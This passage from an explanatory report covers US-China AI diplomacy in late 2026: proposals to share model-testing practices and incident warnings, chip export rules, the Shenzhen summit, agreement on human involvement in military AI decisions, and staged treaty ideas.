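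Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the plan in a speech in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Each could also promptly warn the other about serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

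Washington released its new chip export rule on 16 November, just as Trump was leaving for another meeting with Xi. He often threatens Beijing over technology before such meetings, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not settle their disputes over chips, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On the same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

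After the trip, Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would restrict how armed forces use AI without limiting how much of it they have. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that the two governments' relationship would allow. Scher and colleagues also expect slow progress, and sketch a series of stages that might lead to their treaty. Early on, in the second stage, the two governments would set up an emergency channel and tell each other confidentially, once a year, where the data centres for their most consequential AI systems are and how much computing capacity they have.
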